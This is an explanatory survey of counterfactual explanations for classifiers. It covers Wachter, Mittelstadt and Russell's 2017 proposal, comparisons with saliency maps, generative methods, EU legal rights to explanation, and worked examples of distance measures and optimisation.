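# Counterfactual explanations for image classifiers: from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's proposal to generative methods

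## What a counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is

A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is a copy of a picture, changed as little as possible, that the classifier labels differently from the original. An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of faces into "smiling" and "not smiling", and labels one photograph "smiling". The counterfactual explanation might be a picture of the same person, with the same hair and background but with the lips closed and level, which the classifier labels "not smiling". Comparing the two pictures shows a change that was enough to reverse the decision. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) states the question behind such pictures: "What must change in this image for the model to decide differently?"

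The original photograph is the factual image, the altered one is the counterfactual image, and the label that the altered image has to receive is the target class. When there are only two labels, the target class is the one the classifier did not predict, as it always was in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022), where the classifiers included one for smiles. *Explaining in Style* (2021) phrases the explanation as a conditional sentence (had the input been this other image, the output would have been that other label) and requires the difference between the two images to be easy to explain. An arbitrary photograph of a dog is therefore a poor counterfactual for a photograph of a cat. It gets the other label, but nearly everything in it is different, so it doesn't show which differences matter to the classifier.

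Counterfactual explanations came from outside computer vision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed them in 2017 for automated decisions about people. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) illustrates the proposal with a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage. A counterfactual explanation might be that she would have got the loan if her income had been $10,000 higher. She already understands what income is, but a photograph consists only of pixels, and a list of pixels with new brightness values would not explain a decision to anyone. Much of the work on images is therefore about finding changes that a person can recognise and name.

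A counterfactual explanation concerns the classifier, not the world. *Explaining in Style* describes the aim as showing what the classifier has learned, including its biases, rather than why the true label is what it is. If a smile classifier had come to rely on lipstick because the smiling people in its training photographs happened to wear more of it, a faithful counterfactual could remove the lipstick and leave the smile unchanged. Lipstick would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task.

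### Scores, probabilities and the decision boundary

The input to a classifier is a long list of numbers. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and so 196,608 in all. From these the network computes one score for each class, also called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The class with the highest score supplies the label. A formula called the softmax turns the scores $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to one:

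$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

An edit can raise a class's probability without changing its score. Suppose "smiling" has a score of 2 and "not smiling" a score of 0, which gives "smiling" a probability of 0.88. An edit that lowers the "not smiling" score to −2 and leaves the "smiling" score at 2 raises that probability to 0.98. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the score rather than the probability to search for images typical of a class.

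The decision boundary consists of the images at which two classes tie for the highest score. With two classes, both then have a probability of 0.5. A counterfactual image lies on the far side of this boundary from the factual image, and Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the search for it as a problem of constrained minimisation. In slightly more general notation, with $x$ for the factual image, $x'$ for the counterfactual and $t$ for the target class:

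$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = t \quad \text{and} \quad x' \in \mathcal{M}$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $d$ is a measure of the distance between two images, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the data manifold, the small fraction of possible pixel arrays that are realistic images. (Choosing the 196,608 numbers at random produces something like television static.) *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) describes the same three requirements as "small" but "realistic" semantic changes that alter the decision.

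The realism condition rules out counterfactuals that a search might select by minimising distance alone. Verma and colleagues illustrate this with a point that can cross the decision boundary by a short route that leaves the data manifold or a longer one that stays on it. Both routes end in the target class, but a search that only minimises distance takes the short one. With images, that route tends to end at an adversarial example, an input changed so slightly that people see no difference, although the classifier assigns it to a different class.

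### How counterfactuals differ from saliency maps

The most widespread visual explanations are heat maps laid over the factual image. A saliency map is the basic kind. It marks each pixel according to how sensitive the score for a class is to that pixel. Simonyan and colleagues introduced the standard construction. Close to a given image $I_0$, they approximate the score by a linear function,

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

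so that each entry of $w$ gives the change in the score per unit of change in one input number. A colour image has three such entries for each pixel, and the map keeps the largest absolute value among them.

That last step discards information that a counterfactual would show. The absolute value removes the sign, so a bright spot on the map doesn't show whether lightening or darkening the pixel would raise the score. Taking the largest of three entries removes the colour. Other methods keep the sign, but the gradient itself describes only the effect of a tiny change in each pixel, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. Closing an open mouth changes thousands of pixels at once by large amounts, and the linear approximation is not guaranteed to hold so far from $I_0$.

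Colour and shape illustrate the difference well because they occupy the same pixels. Apples and oranges are both round, so we would expect a competent classifier to tell them apart by colour. *GANMEX* (2020) reports that maps computed by comparison with a blank or blurred picture commonly marked either the background or the edges of the fruit, and marked edges suggest that the classifier relies on shape. Even a map that covered the whole apple evenly would not show whether the classifier used its redness, its size or the texture of its skin. A counterfactual can test one of these possibilities directly, by turning the apple orange while keeping its outline, or by altering the outline while keeping the colour. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) makes the same complaint about maps for colour, pattern and texture in general.

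Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, computed saliency maps on faces for a classifier of pointy noses and a classifier of big noses. Both sets of maps highlighted the nose and could not be told apart, although the classifiers respond to nearly opposite properties. Maps can look alike even for unrelated classes. In *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020), the heat maps of one chihuahua photograph for "chihuahua", "French bulldog" and "tennis ball" are hard to distinguish. A heat map also doesn't show how much of the highlighted area the decision needs, such as whether the dog's eyes would have been enough or the nose was needed too.

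*Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021) describes a smile classifier for which attribution methods pointed to the mouth, yet editing the mouth from open to closed in some photographs lowered the classifier's confidence only slightly. In another photograph, about which the classifier was initially uncertain, darkening the skin and hair produced a confident "no smile". *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?* (2022) examined a different smile classifier and found that its score was closely tied to the shape of the mouth. Lowering the mouth, as in the opening example, is therefore a guess at what would change a particular classifier's output until someone makes the edit and runs the classifier on the result.

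Saliency maps are still useful. Computing one is very fast, since it takes a single backward pass through the network, and it requires no model of what faces look like. A counterfactual shows only one sufficient change, when there may be several. Bender and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that stops labelling a person "blond" if the hair gets darker, but also if the person acquires a beard. They regard the two kinds of explanation as complementary.

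Papers use the word "counterfactual" for different kinds of explanation. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses "counterfactual explanations" for heat maps computed with the sign of the gradient reversed, which mark regions whose removal would make the network more confident of a given class. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) generates altered images, but uses them to compute a better saliency map.

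### Generators and latent spaces

A method needs some model of what realistic images look like in order to change a mouth rather than scattered pixels. Methods usually use a generator, which is a model trained on images to produce or edit realistic ones. Four kinds of generator appear repeatedly in the literature.

An autoencoder has an encoder network, which compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers called its code, and a decoder network, which rebuilds the image from the code. The space of these codes is called the latent space. Because the decoder has learned to produce only images like those in its training set, a small movement in latent space tends to produce a recognisable change, such as a narrower nose, whereas an equal movement in pixel space might produce speckle. Cohen and colleagues therefore use an autoencoder's latent space in place of the data manifold, which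 nobody can write down exactly. A common variant, the variational autoencoder (VAE), also learns to decode randomly drawn codes into plausible images.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns codes into images, and the discriminator tries to distinguish these images from real photographs, which pushes the generator to produce more realistic images. An explanation has to start from an existing photograph, but a GAN alone doesn't provide a way to convert a photograph back into a code. *Explaining in Style* solves this by training an encoder alongside the GAN.

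Every step in an invertible network can run backwards. Images and codes correspond one to one, so encoding and decoding lose nothing, but the code must be as long as the image. Bender and colleagues name Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals as a method that searches for counterfactuals in the latent space of such a network.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, random noise gradually replaces an image $x$, until after many steps only noise remains. Jeanneret and colleagues write the noisy image at step $t$ as

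$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\alpha_t$ falls from near one to near zero as $t$ grows. A network learns to undo this a step at a time, and when it starts from pure noise it produces a new image. For a counterfactual, Jeanneret and colleagues noise the factual image only part of the way, so that its coarse layout survives, and then steer the denoising towards the target class. The partly noised images play the role of the latent space. Kazimi and colleagues use a diffusion model that takes written instructions, and can therefore ask it for a beard by name. Flow models, which are close relatives, learn a continuous path from one distribution, often noise, to another.

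Any generator a method uses is a second learned model with its own biases. A GAN trained mostly on photographs of smiling women in make-up may add make-up whenever it adds a smile, regardless of whether the classifier responds to make-up. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) states that the picture may reflect the classifier's decision boundary, what the generator has learned a normal image looks like, or accidents of the optimisation, and that the viewer cannot easily tell which. A counterfactual's fidelity is the degree to which it shows what the classifier responds to rather than an artefact of the search or the generator.

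### Access to the classifier

The available search methods depend on how much access a person has to the classifier. Verma and colleagues distinguish three levels. With output access, a person can only submit images and read the labels or scores, as a customer of a commercial image-recognition service does. With gradient access, they can also compute how the score changes with each input value, and therefore in which direction to change the image. For a neural network, full access means having its architecture and its weights (the learned parameters), which also makes it possible to compute gradients. Methods that need full access use either exact solvers, which work for models with a linear or piecewise linear structure, or the branches of decision trees.

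Jeanneret and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues rely on gradients, as saliency maps do. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) manages with output access. It uses the classifier's predictions to pick out the images of each class, and from these a diffusion model learns what distinguishes, say, the faces that the classifier labels "smiling". *LeapFactual* (2025) goes further and treats human annotators as a possible "classifier", since a person can label faces but has no gradient to offer. (In the experiment a pretrained network stood in for the person.)

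Access to the classifier is separate from access to images. Jeanneret and colleagues need the training data, though not the labels, to train their diffusion model, and they count this as a limitation. A hospital might well let outsiders query its classifier but refuse to release any scans.

### What a practitioner has to decide

The first step in producing a counterfactual is to choose the target class. A classifier with two classes allows only one target, but ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has a thousand classes, so an image of a cougar has many possible targets. Guo and colleagues follow earlier work in pairing classes that look alike, cougar with cheetah and Persian cat with Egyptian cat. For these pairs, the change can be small, and a viewer may be able to see what it consists of.

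The choice of counterfactual also depends on how distance is measured. "As little as possible" may refer to the total change in pixel values, the number of pixels that change, or a movement in latent space, and these measures lead to different pictures. Bender and colleagues consider a face on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious". Slightly adjusting unrelated pixels across the whole picture would move it over the boundary with the smallest pixel distance, but they would rather change the mouth clearly and leave everything else as it was.

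The choice of generator depends partly on the level of access and partly on the subject matter, since a generator trained on faces can't produce street scenes. It also determines which checks are necessary. At minimum, the classifier should be run on the finished image to confirm that the label has changed. Passing this check does not establish fidelity, and visual quality is not evidence of it. Bender and colleagues argue that a poor-looking counterfactual that correctly shows which features the classifier uses is more useful than a good-looking one that does not.

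The audience also matters, though it tends to be considered last. A developer trying to repair a classifier needs several counterfactuals for the same photograph, because the classifier may have several faults. A person affected by one decision is probably better served by one clear change. In specialised fields, the viewer must also be able to name what has changed. Kazimi and colleagues observe that identifying the altered attribute in a medical image can take considerable expertise. A change in a retinal scan that an ophthalmologist recognises at once may look like a smudge to the engineer who built the classifier.

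## Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's case for explaining decisions from the outside

A bank that rejects a loan application usually does not want to publish its model, and few applicants could understand it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argued that the bank can still explain its decision. They wrote for people affected by decisions rather than for system developers, and much of their paper concerns European data protection law.

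### The dispute over a right to explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, mentions an explanation of an automated decision only once, in recital 71 of its preamble. The preamble helps courts interpret the law but isn't binding. Articles 13 to 15, which are binding, require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Some scholars read this phrase as a right to learn why a system made a particular decision about them. Wachter and colleagues read it as a duty to give a general overview, such as which categories of data the system uses. They pointed out that the European Parliament had proposed including a right to an explanation in the binding text, and that the final version left it out.

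Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell saw four barriers to explaining decisions by disclosing how a model works. The first was the lack of a binding right to an explanation. Second, even a binding right would cover few cases, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only when the decision is solely automated and has legal or similarly significant effects. Third, a complex model is technically hard to explain, and the explanation may mean little to the person who gets it. Human working memory holds about seven items, and the largest networks of the time had more than ten million parameters. Fourth, organisations have reasons to keep their models private, since disclosure could reveal trade secrets or other people's data, or help applicants to game the system.

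Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people act, and they named three aims: to understand why the system reached a decision, to contest the decision, and to learn what would have to change to get a better result in future. Their example is a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. She now knows that her income mattered. If the bank's records understate it, she has grounds to contest the refusal. The GDPR lets her correct wrong data, but on their reading it doesn't oblige the bank to tell her which data influenced the decision, so without an explanation she might have to check tens of thousands of entries. If the bank's figure is right, she knows what pay rise would make it worth applying again.

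Counterfactual explanations don't require a description of the model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed that organisations give them for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not a human took part, which went well beyond what they thought the law required.

### The definition and its philosophical sources

The general definition has the same form as the loan example. A system returned the score $p$ because certain variables had the values $v$. If those variables had had the values $v'$ instead, and all other variables had remained constant, it would have returned $p'$. With $f$ for the system and $u$ for the values of all the other variables, the explanation makes two claims:

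$$f(v, u) = p \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(v', u) = p'$$

Many different changes can satisfy the second equation. Ideally, the explanation uses one that alters the values as little as possible.

The clause about the other variables makes the statement easy to check, because anyone who can query the system can enter the changed values and see the result. It also makes the statement somewhat artificial. If the applicant raises her income by changing jobs, she will have spent less time with her current employer, and she may be refused again if the model uses length of employment. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that they were treating variables as independent, and gave two reasons. First, people can use the explanation to look for errors in their records, and an error in one entry need not affect the others. Second, a model of how variables such as age, body mass index and number of pregnancies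 influence each other is very hard to build and to explain to a layperson. Where a realistic alternative requires several changes at once, Wachter and colleagues suggested computing them together, for instance a new income along with a new career.

This clause is harder to apply to photographs. An image classifier's variables are pixel values, not attributes such as "smiling". If an edit changes only the pixels of the mouth, the cheeks and eyes may no longer match the new expression. A viewer wants to hold the person's identity, hair and background constant, but the definition doesn't say how.

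The idea of a smallest change comes from the philosopher David Lewis. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), he asks when a sentence such as "if she had struck the match, it would have lit" is true. His answer is roughly that it is true if the match lights in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which she strikes it. Worlds in which she strikes it under water don't count, since they differ from ours more than necessary.

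Lewis starts from a supposition and asks what would follow, whereas Wachter and colleagues start from a result, the granted loan, and look for the closest possible world in which it occurs. Closeness then becomes a distance between two lists of numbers, and someone has to choose how to measure it. They note that philosophers have long debated this without agreeing, and they leave the choice to the particular application. They also doubt that the single closest world is always the most useful one to report.

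Their reason for calling the result an explanation comes from the theory of knowledge. Robert Nozick argued in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that a person knows something only if her belief is sensitive to the truth, meaning that she would not hold it if it were false. Someone who looks at a clock stopped at twelve when it is in fact noon fails this test, because she would have believed it was noon whenever she looked. Wachter and colleagues adapt the condition to "If q were false, S would not believe p." Here $q$ can be any fact, and it explains S's belief in $p$ in the sense that the belief depends on it.

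They illustrate this with someone who trusts a person because that person is a Capricorn. Star signs have nothing to do with trustworthiness, but the explanation is still correct because it describes why the believer holds the belief. If S is a classifier, "believes p" becomes "outputs p", and the explanation can be true even if nobody knows what causes what in the world.

### Earlier explanations of automated decisions

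Expert systems, an early form of artificial intelligence, gave similar explanations. They applied rules written by people and could list the conditions of the rule they had used. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends a tax cut because inflation is high and there is a trade deficit. They rewrite its answer as two counterfactuals: the system would not have recommended the cut if inflation had been lower, or if there had been no trade deficit.

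The rules in expert systems such as MYCIN, which identified bacteria, didn't explain how their conditions were determined. One MYCIN rule applied to organisms with a certain stain and a round shape, but a person had to determine both. If a neural network determines them from a microscope image, the rule explains only the last step. A counterfactual search can still be applied to the whole system, because it only has to find a similar sample that the system classifies differently.

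The closest predecessor in machine learning was David Martens and Foster Provost's work on document classifiers. Their explanation is a set of words whose removal would change the label. For example, removing certain words from a web page might stop a classifier from labeling it "adult". Wachter and colleagues considered this the only earlier work in machine learning that shared their interest in changing the outcome. However, the method could only delete words, and it doesn't extend easily to adding words or to continuous quantities such as income or pixel brightness.

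Most other explanations in machine learning approximated the model near one input with something simpler, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell count saliency maps among them. These approximations trade off accuracy, simplicity and the range of inputs over which they hold. Wachter and her colleagues knew of no research on how to convey such limits to a layperson. A counterfactual avoids this problem because it compares only two inputs and implies nothing about any others.

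### What "without opening the black box" means

The phrase in the paper's title describes what the recipient learns. The loan applicant learns that the result depended on her income and how different her income would have had to be to change it. She learns nothing about the model's formula, its weights or the other people in its data.

The bank needs more than that to compute the explanation. Wachter and colleagues hold the model's weights fixed and adjust the input until the output reaches the target. They use Adam, a standard algorithm for training networks, which follows gradients. They count it as an advantage that modern networks are differentiable, since this makes the search efficient. Their method, as they ran it, therefore requires gradient access, even though the explanation reveals no gradients. This can confuse readers of later papers, which often use "black-box" for a method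 that needs only output access. (The authors also warned that on photographs such a search can end at adversarial examples, and that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations of images until researchers could better characterise what real images are.)

Keeping the model closed limits what the recipient can verify. If she could query the model, she could submit the changed data and confirm that the decision changes, but not that the bank had looked for the smallest change or hadn't passed over a more useful one. A researcher studying an image classifier can usually verify more, because the same person runs the search and reads the result.

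### What one counterfactual leaves out

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell state that a counterfactual reveals only some of the facts on which a decision depends. If the closest counterfactual changes a person's race, then the system's treatment of that person depends on race, although this alone does not prove illegal discrimination. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. Suppose a bank's model requires an income of £45,000 from black applicants and £35,000 from white applicants. A black applicant who earns £30,000 may be told, correctly, that they needed £15,000 more, without learning that a white applicant would have needed £10,000 less. In the paper's test on law-school data, the counterfactuals changed the race of black students but never that of white students, so a reader who saw only a white student's explanation would have missed the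 dependence on race.

Wachter and colleagues thought that statistics on many decisions would generally work better than explanations of individual ones for finding systematic bias. They also distinguished their proposal from "counterfactual fairness", a criterion that Kusner and colleagues proposed in the same year. That criterion requires a decision to stay the same when a person's race or sex is changed, whereas Wachter and colleagues look for changes that would produce a different decision.

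A counterfactual may also name something the person cannot change, such as her age, when a change in her savings would have been enough too. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose offering several different counterfactuals. This makes it more likely that one of them is useful, but somebody then has to decide which ones to show.

### Hidden assumptions and manipulation

That choice is central to the criticism by Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). They argue that these explanations are useful only under assumptions that are easy to overlook:

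- A change in a variable corresponds to something a person can do. One of the 2017 paper's own examples tells a patient that her diabetes risk score would be 0.51 if her serum insulin level were 154.3, which isn't an instruction that anyone can simply follow.
- The spread of each variable in the training data is enough to put different variables on a common scale. For a particular person, an extra £5,000 of income may be far harder to obtain than the data suggest.
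- The variables matter only for the decision at hand. In reality, a step that helps someone to get a loan may harm her in another part of her life.
- The model is stable over time, has only two outcomes, and is monotonic, which here means that if £45,000 is enough then £50,000 is enough too.

The 2017 paper partly answers some of these points. It describes its distance measure as a first choice to refine for each task, and it lists how easily a variable can change as something to consider when selecting counterfactuals. It also suggests that an organisation could deal with changes in the model by continuing to use the old one for people who have received an explanation, or by promising by contract to grant the loan if they meet the stated condition within a certain period.

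These answers leave much to the discretion of the organisation that made the decision. Barocas and colleagues object to this power because a bank can pick, from many true explanations, the ones that suit it. To choose well for the applicant, the bank would have to know what she can change, and so would have to collect more information about her life. Useful explanations can also conflict with secrecy, because each one reveals something about the model's decision boundary. I know of no reply that removes the objection about power, and it also applies to images. Nobody needs to act on a counterfactual photograph, so it mostly stops mattering what a person can feasibly change, but whoever chooses the distance measure and the generator still strongly influences which of many possible changes the viewer sees.

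Slack, Hilgard, Lakkaraju and Singh showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) that a dishonest organisation can even train a model to mislead the search for counterfactuals. A search that follows gradients can stop at a nearby solution that isn't the best one, and a slightly different starting point may lead it to another. Slack and colleagues trained models that exploit this. When an auditor compares the counterfactuals of two groups, they require similar effort, so the model looks fair. But if the organisation adds a small, fixed perturbation to the data of one group, the search finds much easier changes for that group. In experiments with data on loans and violent crime, these changes were up to twenty times smaller.

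One defence is to start the search from several random points and keep the best result, as Wachter and colleagues already did to avoid poor solutions. This makes a single rigged starting point less effective, but it can't guarantee that the search has found the smallest change. Even if the search has been manipulated, one query can confirm that the changed input gets the other result. But the manipulation undermines the claim that the change was the smallest available, and any comparison between groups that relies on that claim.

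### What European law now requires

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), has since rejected the view that the GDPR contains no binding right to an explanation. The case, C-203/22, began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed trade secrecy for the rest. The information it sent her even indicated that her credit standing was very good.

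On 27 February 2025, the Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced about them. The Court reasoned that the main purpose of this information is to let people contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. Wachter and colleagues had found no such link between the right to information and the right to contest.

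The Court came much closer to their proposal on the content of an explanation. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For profiling of this kind, the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the customer to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, though the Court didn't mention the smallest change. It also required that the customer be able to understand which of her data the company had used. A counterfactual about income alone doesn't tell her whether the company used her address, so a company that offers nothing else may not meet this requirement.

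The company can still object that the information is a trade secret, but it can no longer decide the matter itself. It must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems, listed in Annex III, to make a decision that significantly affects a person. If she considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand an explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the right can cover cases in which a human official acts on a system's output.

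It is less clear whether anyone can make much use of this right yet. The amended timetable, in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, sets a general starting date of 2 August 2026 and lists no exception for Article 86, so that article already applies. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify the systems in Annex III as high-risk. It also exempts most systems that are on the market before then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Someone who asks for an explanation in late 2026 can cite Article 86, but the organisation may answer that its system does not yet count as high-risk.

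Both laws concern decisions about people, and most image classifiers do not make such decisions. These rights do not cover a program that labels photographs of dogs or street scenes, or most of the face classifiers in research papers, since nobody loses a loan or a job because of their output. Annex III does include some biometric systems, and a company might reject job applicants based on their faces. But with a typical image classifier, nobody has a decision to contest or a better result to seek next time. Only the aim of understanding still applies, and the person who wants to understand the classifier is usually its developer.

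## Setting up the search: target, distance and optimiser

To find a counterfactual, a developer has to turn "the smallest change that alters the decision" into a quantity that a computer can minimise. Wachter and colleagues did this with a single formula, and most of the methods that Verma and colleagues reviewed three years later use gradients to minimise some variant of it:

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

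Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the counterfactual, $f(x')$ is the model's output for $x'$ and $y'$ is the target output. The squared term penalises missing the target, the distance $d(x, x')$ penalises moving away from the original input, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the first penalty relative to the second.

The maximum over $\lambda$ forces $f(x')$ to equal the target $y'$. If they differ at all, the sum grows without limit as $\lambda$ increases, so the maximum is finite only when they are equal. Among the $x'$ that meet the target, the minimisation selects the one nearest to $x$. The formula therefore restates the constrained problem from the opening section without the condition that the result be realistic.

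Since no program can use an infinite $\lambda$, Wachter and colleagues solve for $x'$ with one value of $\lambda$, then increase it and solve again until the output is close enough to the target. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, warns that this becomes unstable. Meeting the target within a tight tolerance requires a large $\lambda$, which makes the objective form a deep, narrow valley around the decision boundary. Gradient-based algorithms tend to bounce between the valley's steep sides and make slow progress along its floor, where the nearer counterfactuals are.

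The choice of optimiser matters less. Adam adjusts each variable's step size using recent gradients, but Wachter and colleagues found that any algorithm capable of training the classifier seemed to work equally well. All of these algorithms need to be run from several random starting points because they can stop at a local minimum, a point that no small change improves.

### Measuring the size of a change

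Income in pounds and age in years have no common unit, so the sum of a change in each means nothing until somebody sets an exchange rate. Wachter and colleagues take the rate from the data. For each variable $k$ they compute the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance of a person's value from the median value:

$$\mathrm{MAD}_k = \operatorname{median}_j \bigl|\,X_{j,k} - \operatorname{median}_l (X_{l,k})\,\bigr|$$

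Suppose five applicants earn 20, 25, 35, 45 and 90 thousand pounds. The median is 35, the distances from it are 15, 10, 0, 10 and 55, and the median of those distances, the MAD, is 10. If the richest applicant earned 900 instead of 90, the MAD would still be 10, whereas the standard deviation would rise from 25 to about 348. Wachter and colleagues preferred the MAD because it is robust to extreme values.

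The distance is then the sum of the absolute changes, each divided by the MAD of its variable:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Mathematicians call a sum of absolute changes the L1 norm or Manhattan distance. Because of the division, the same change adds less to the distance when the variable differs a lot between people than when it hardly differs.

The formula fails for variables with only two values. At least half of the people share one of the values, so the MAD is zero and the formula would divide by it. Russell instead uses the standard deviation, rescaled to be comparable with the MAD. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, count any change of category as a distance of 1, regardless of how common each category is in the data, because a new degree, for example, is hard to earn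 however many people already have one.

### A worked example

An invented bank scores its applicants with the formula

$$\text{score} = 0.05 \cdot \text{income} - 0.10 \cdot \text{debt} - 1.25$$

with both amounts in thousands of pounds, and lends to anyone who scores 0 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 5 scores −0.25, so the bank refuses her. The target is 0.

With a plain L1 distance, the search cuts her debt by 2.5. She would have to raise her income by 5 for the same effect, because each thousand pounds of debt changes the score by 0.10 and each thousand of income by only 0.05. Suppose the MAD is 10 for income and 2 for debt. Dividing each change by its feature's MAD gives a distance of 2.5/2 = 1.25 for cutting the debt and 5/10 = 0.5 for raising the income, so the weighted search raises her income to 35 and leaves her debt unchanged.

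Both searches change only one variable because, under L1, each unit of change in a variable adds the same amount to the distance. If changing income closes the first tenth of the gap with the least added distance, it also does so for the last tenth, and using debt for any part of the gap would increase the total. Squared Euclidean distance adds up the squares of the changes, so the first small change in any variable adds almost nothing and each further unit adds more. Spreading the change across variables therefore gives a smaller total. The search raises income by 1 and cuts debt by 2, for a total of 1 + 4 = 5, whereas cutting debt alone would give 2.5² = 6.25. With two variables this makes little difference to the reader, but with fifty it could produce an explanation that lists fifty small adjustments.

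The same example shows what $\lambda$ does. Under the weighted L1 distance only income moves, so if it rises by $a$, the search minimises

$$\lambda\,(0.25 - 0.05a)^2 + \frac{a}{10}$$

At $a = 0$ the slope of this expression is $0.1 - 0.025\lambda$, which is negative only if $\lambda$ is greater than 4. Below that value, any change in income increases the expression, so the search returns the applicant unchanged. Above 4, the best $a$ leaves the score $1/\lambda$ short of the target. At $\lambda = 10$ her income is 33 and her score −0.1, and at $\lambda = 100$ they are 34.8 and −0.01. The score approaches 0 as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches it, so the bank would still refuse every applicant that this search proposes. A developer can fix this by setting the target slightly past the cut-off. With a target of 0.02 and $\lambda = 100$, the search returns an income of 35.2 and a score of 0.01.

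Fixing the weights in advance means compromising between reaching the target and staying close to the original input. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) reports results for five weights on the target and five on closeness, using three standard data sets about income, reoffending and credit. A heavier weight on closeness gave smaller changes but typically a lower flip rate (fewer results crossed the decision boundary). A heavier weight on the target usually had the opposite effect.

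### The law-school and diabetes experiments

Wachter and colleagues tested three distances on records of American law students. Fairness researchers often use these data because classifiers trained on them are biased against black students. Wachter and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 units to predict a student's first-year average grade from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and entrance exam (LSAT) score. Predictions were scaled so that 0 was average, and they searched for what would have to change for a student's prediction to be 0.

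The third of their five students was black, with a GPA of 3.3 and an LSAT score of 28.0, and the network predicted −0.77. The data record race as 0 for white and 1 for black. For this student the searches returned the following:

| Distance | Race free to take any value | Race restricted to 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean | GPA 3.5, LSAT 28.1, race −0.3 | GPA 5.3, LSAT 28.9, race 0 |
| Squared Euclidean, scaled by standard deviation | GPA 3.5, LSAT 39.8, race 0.4 | GPA 3.4, LSAT 33.4, race 0 |
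| L1, scaled by MAD | GPA 3.3, LSAT 34.4, race 0.1 | GPA 3.3, LSAT 33.5, race 0 |

The middle column contains invalid values for race because the optimiser treats race as a continuous variable, and the network can compute a prediction for −0.3 just as it can for 1. Capping the variable between 0 and 1 would rule out −0.3 but not 0.4. Wachter and colleagues instead ran the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept whichever result was closer to the student's original data. For this student, the closer result always had race fixed at 0.

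In the first row, this repair produces a GPA of 5.3, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale. Unscaled distance treats one point of GPA as equal to one point of LSAT, although GPA has a much smaller range. Once the search can no longer use a race of −0.3, it therefore puts most of the change into GPA. Scaling by the standard deviation brings the GPA back to 3.4. The L1 distance leaves it unchanged at 3.3 and so allows the shortest explanation, that the prediction would be average if the student had an LSAT score of 33.5 and were white.

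Every entry in the table is a solution to the same problem for the same student and network. Only the distance and the permitted values differ, yet one solution is a small gain in GPA and another is a large gain in the exam score.

Running one search per permitted value is manageable for a single two-valued variable, but the number of runs multiplies with each additional variable. Russell estimates that a data set on home-equity credit from the scoring company FICO would need about $4^{11}$, or four million, runs. He instead drops the penalty and its $\lambda$, states the target and the permitted values as explicit constraints, and gives the problem to an exact solver. This guarantees a valid record but works only for linear classifiers.

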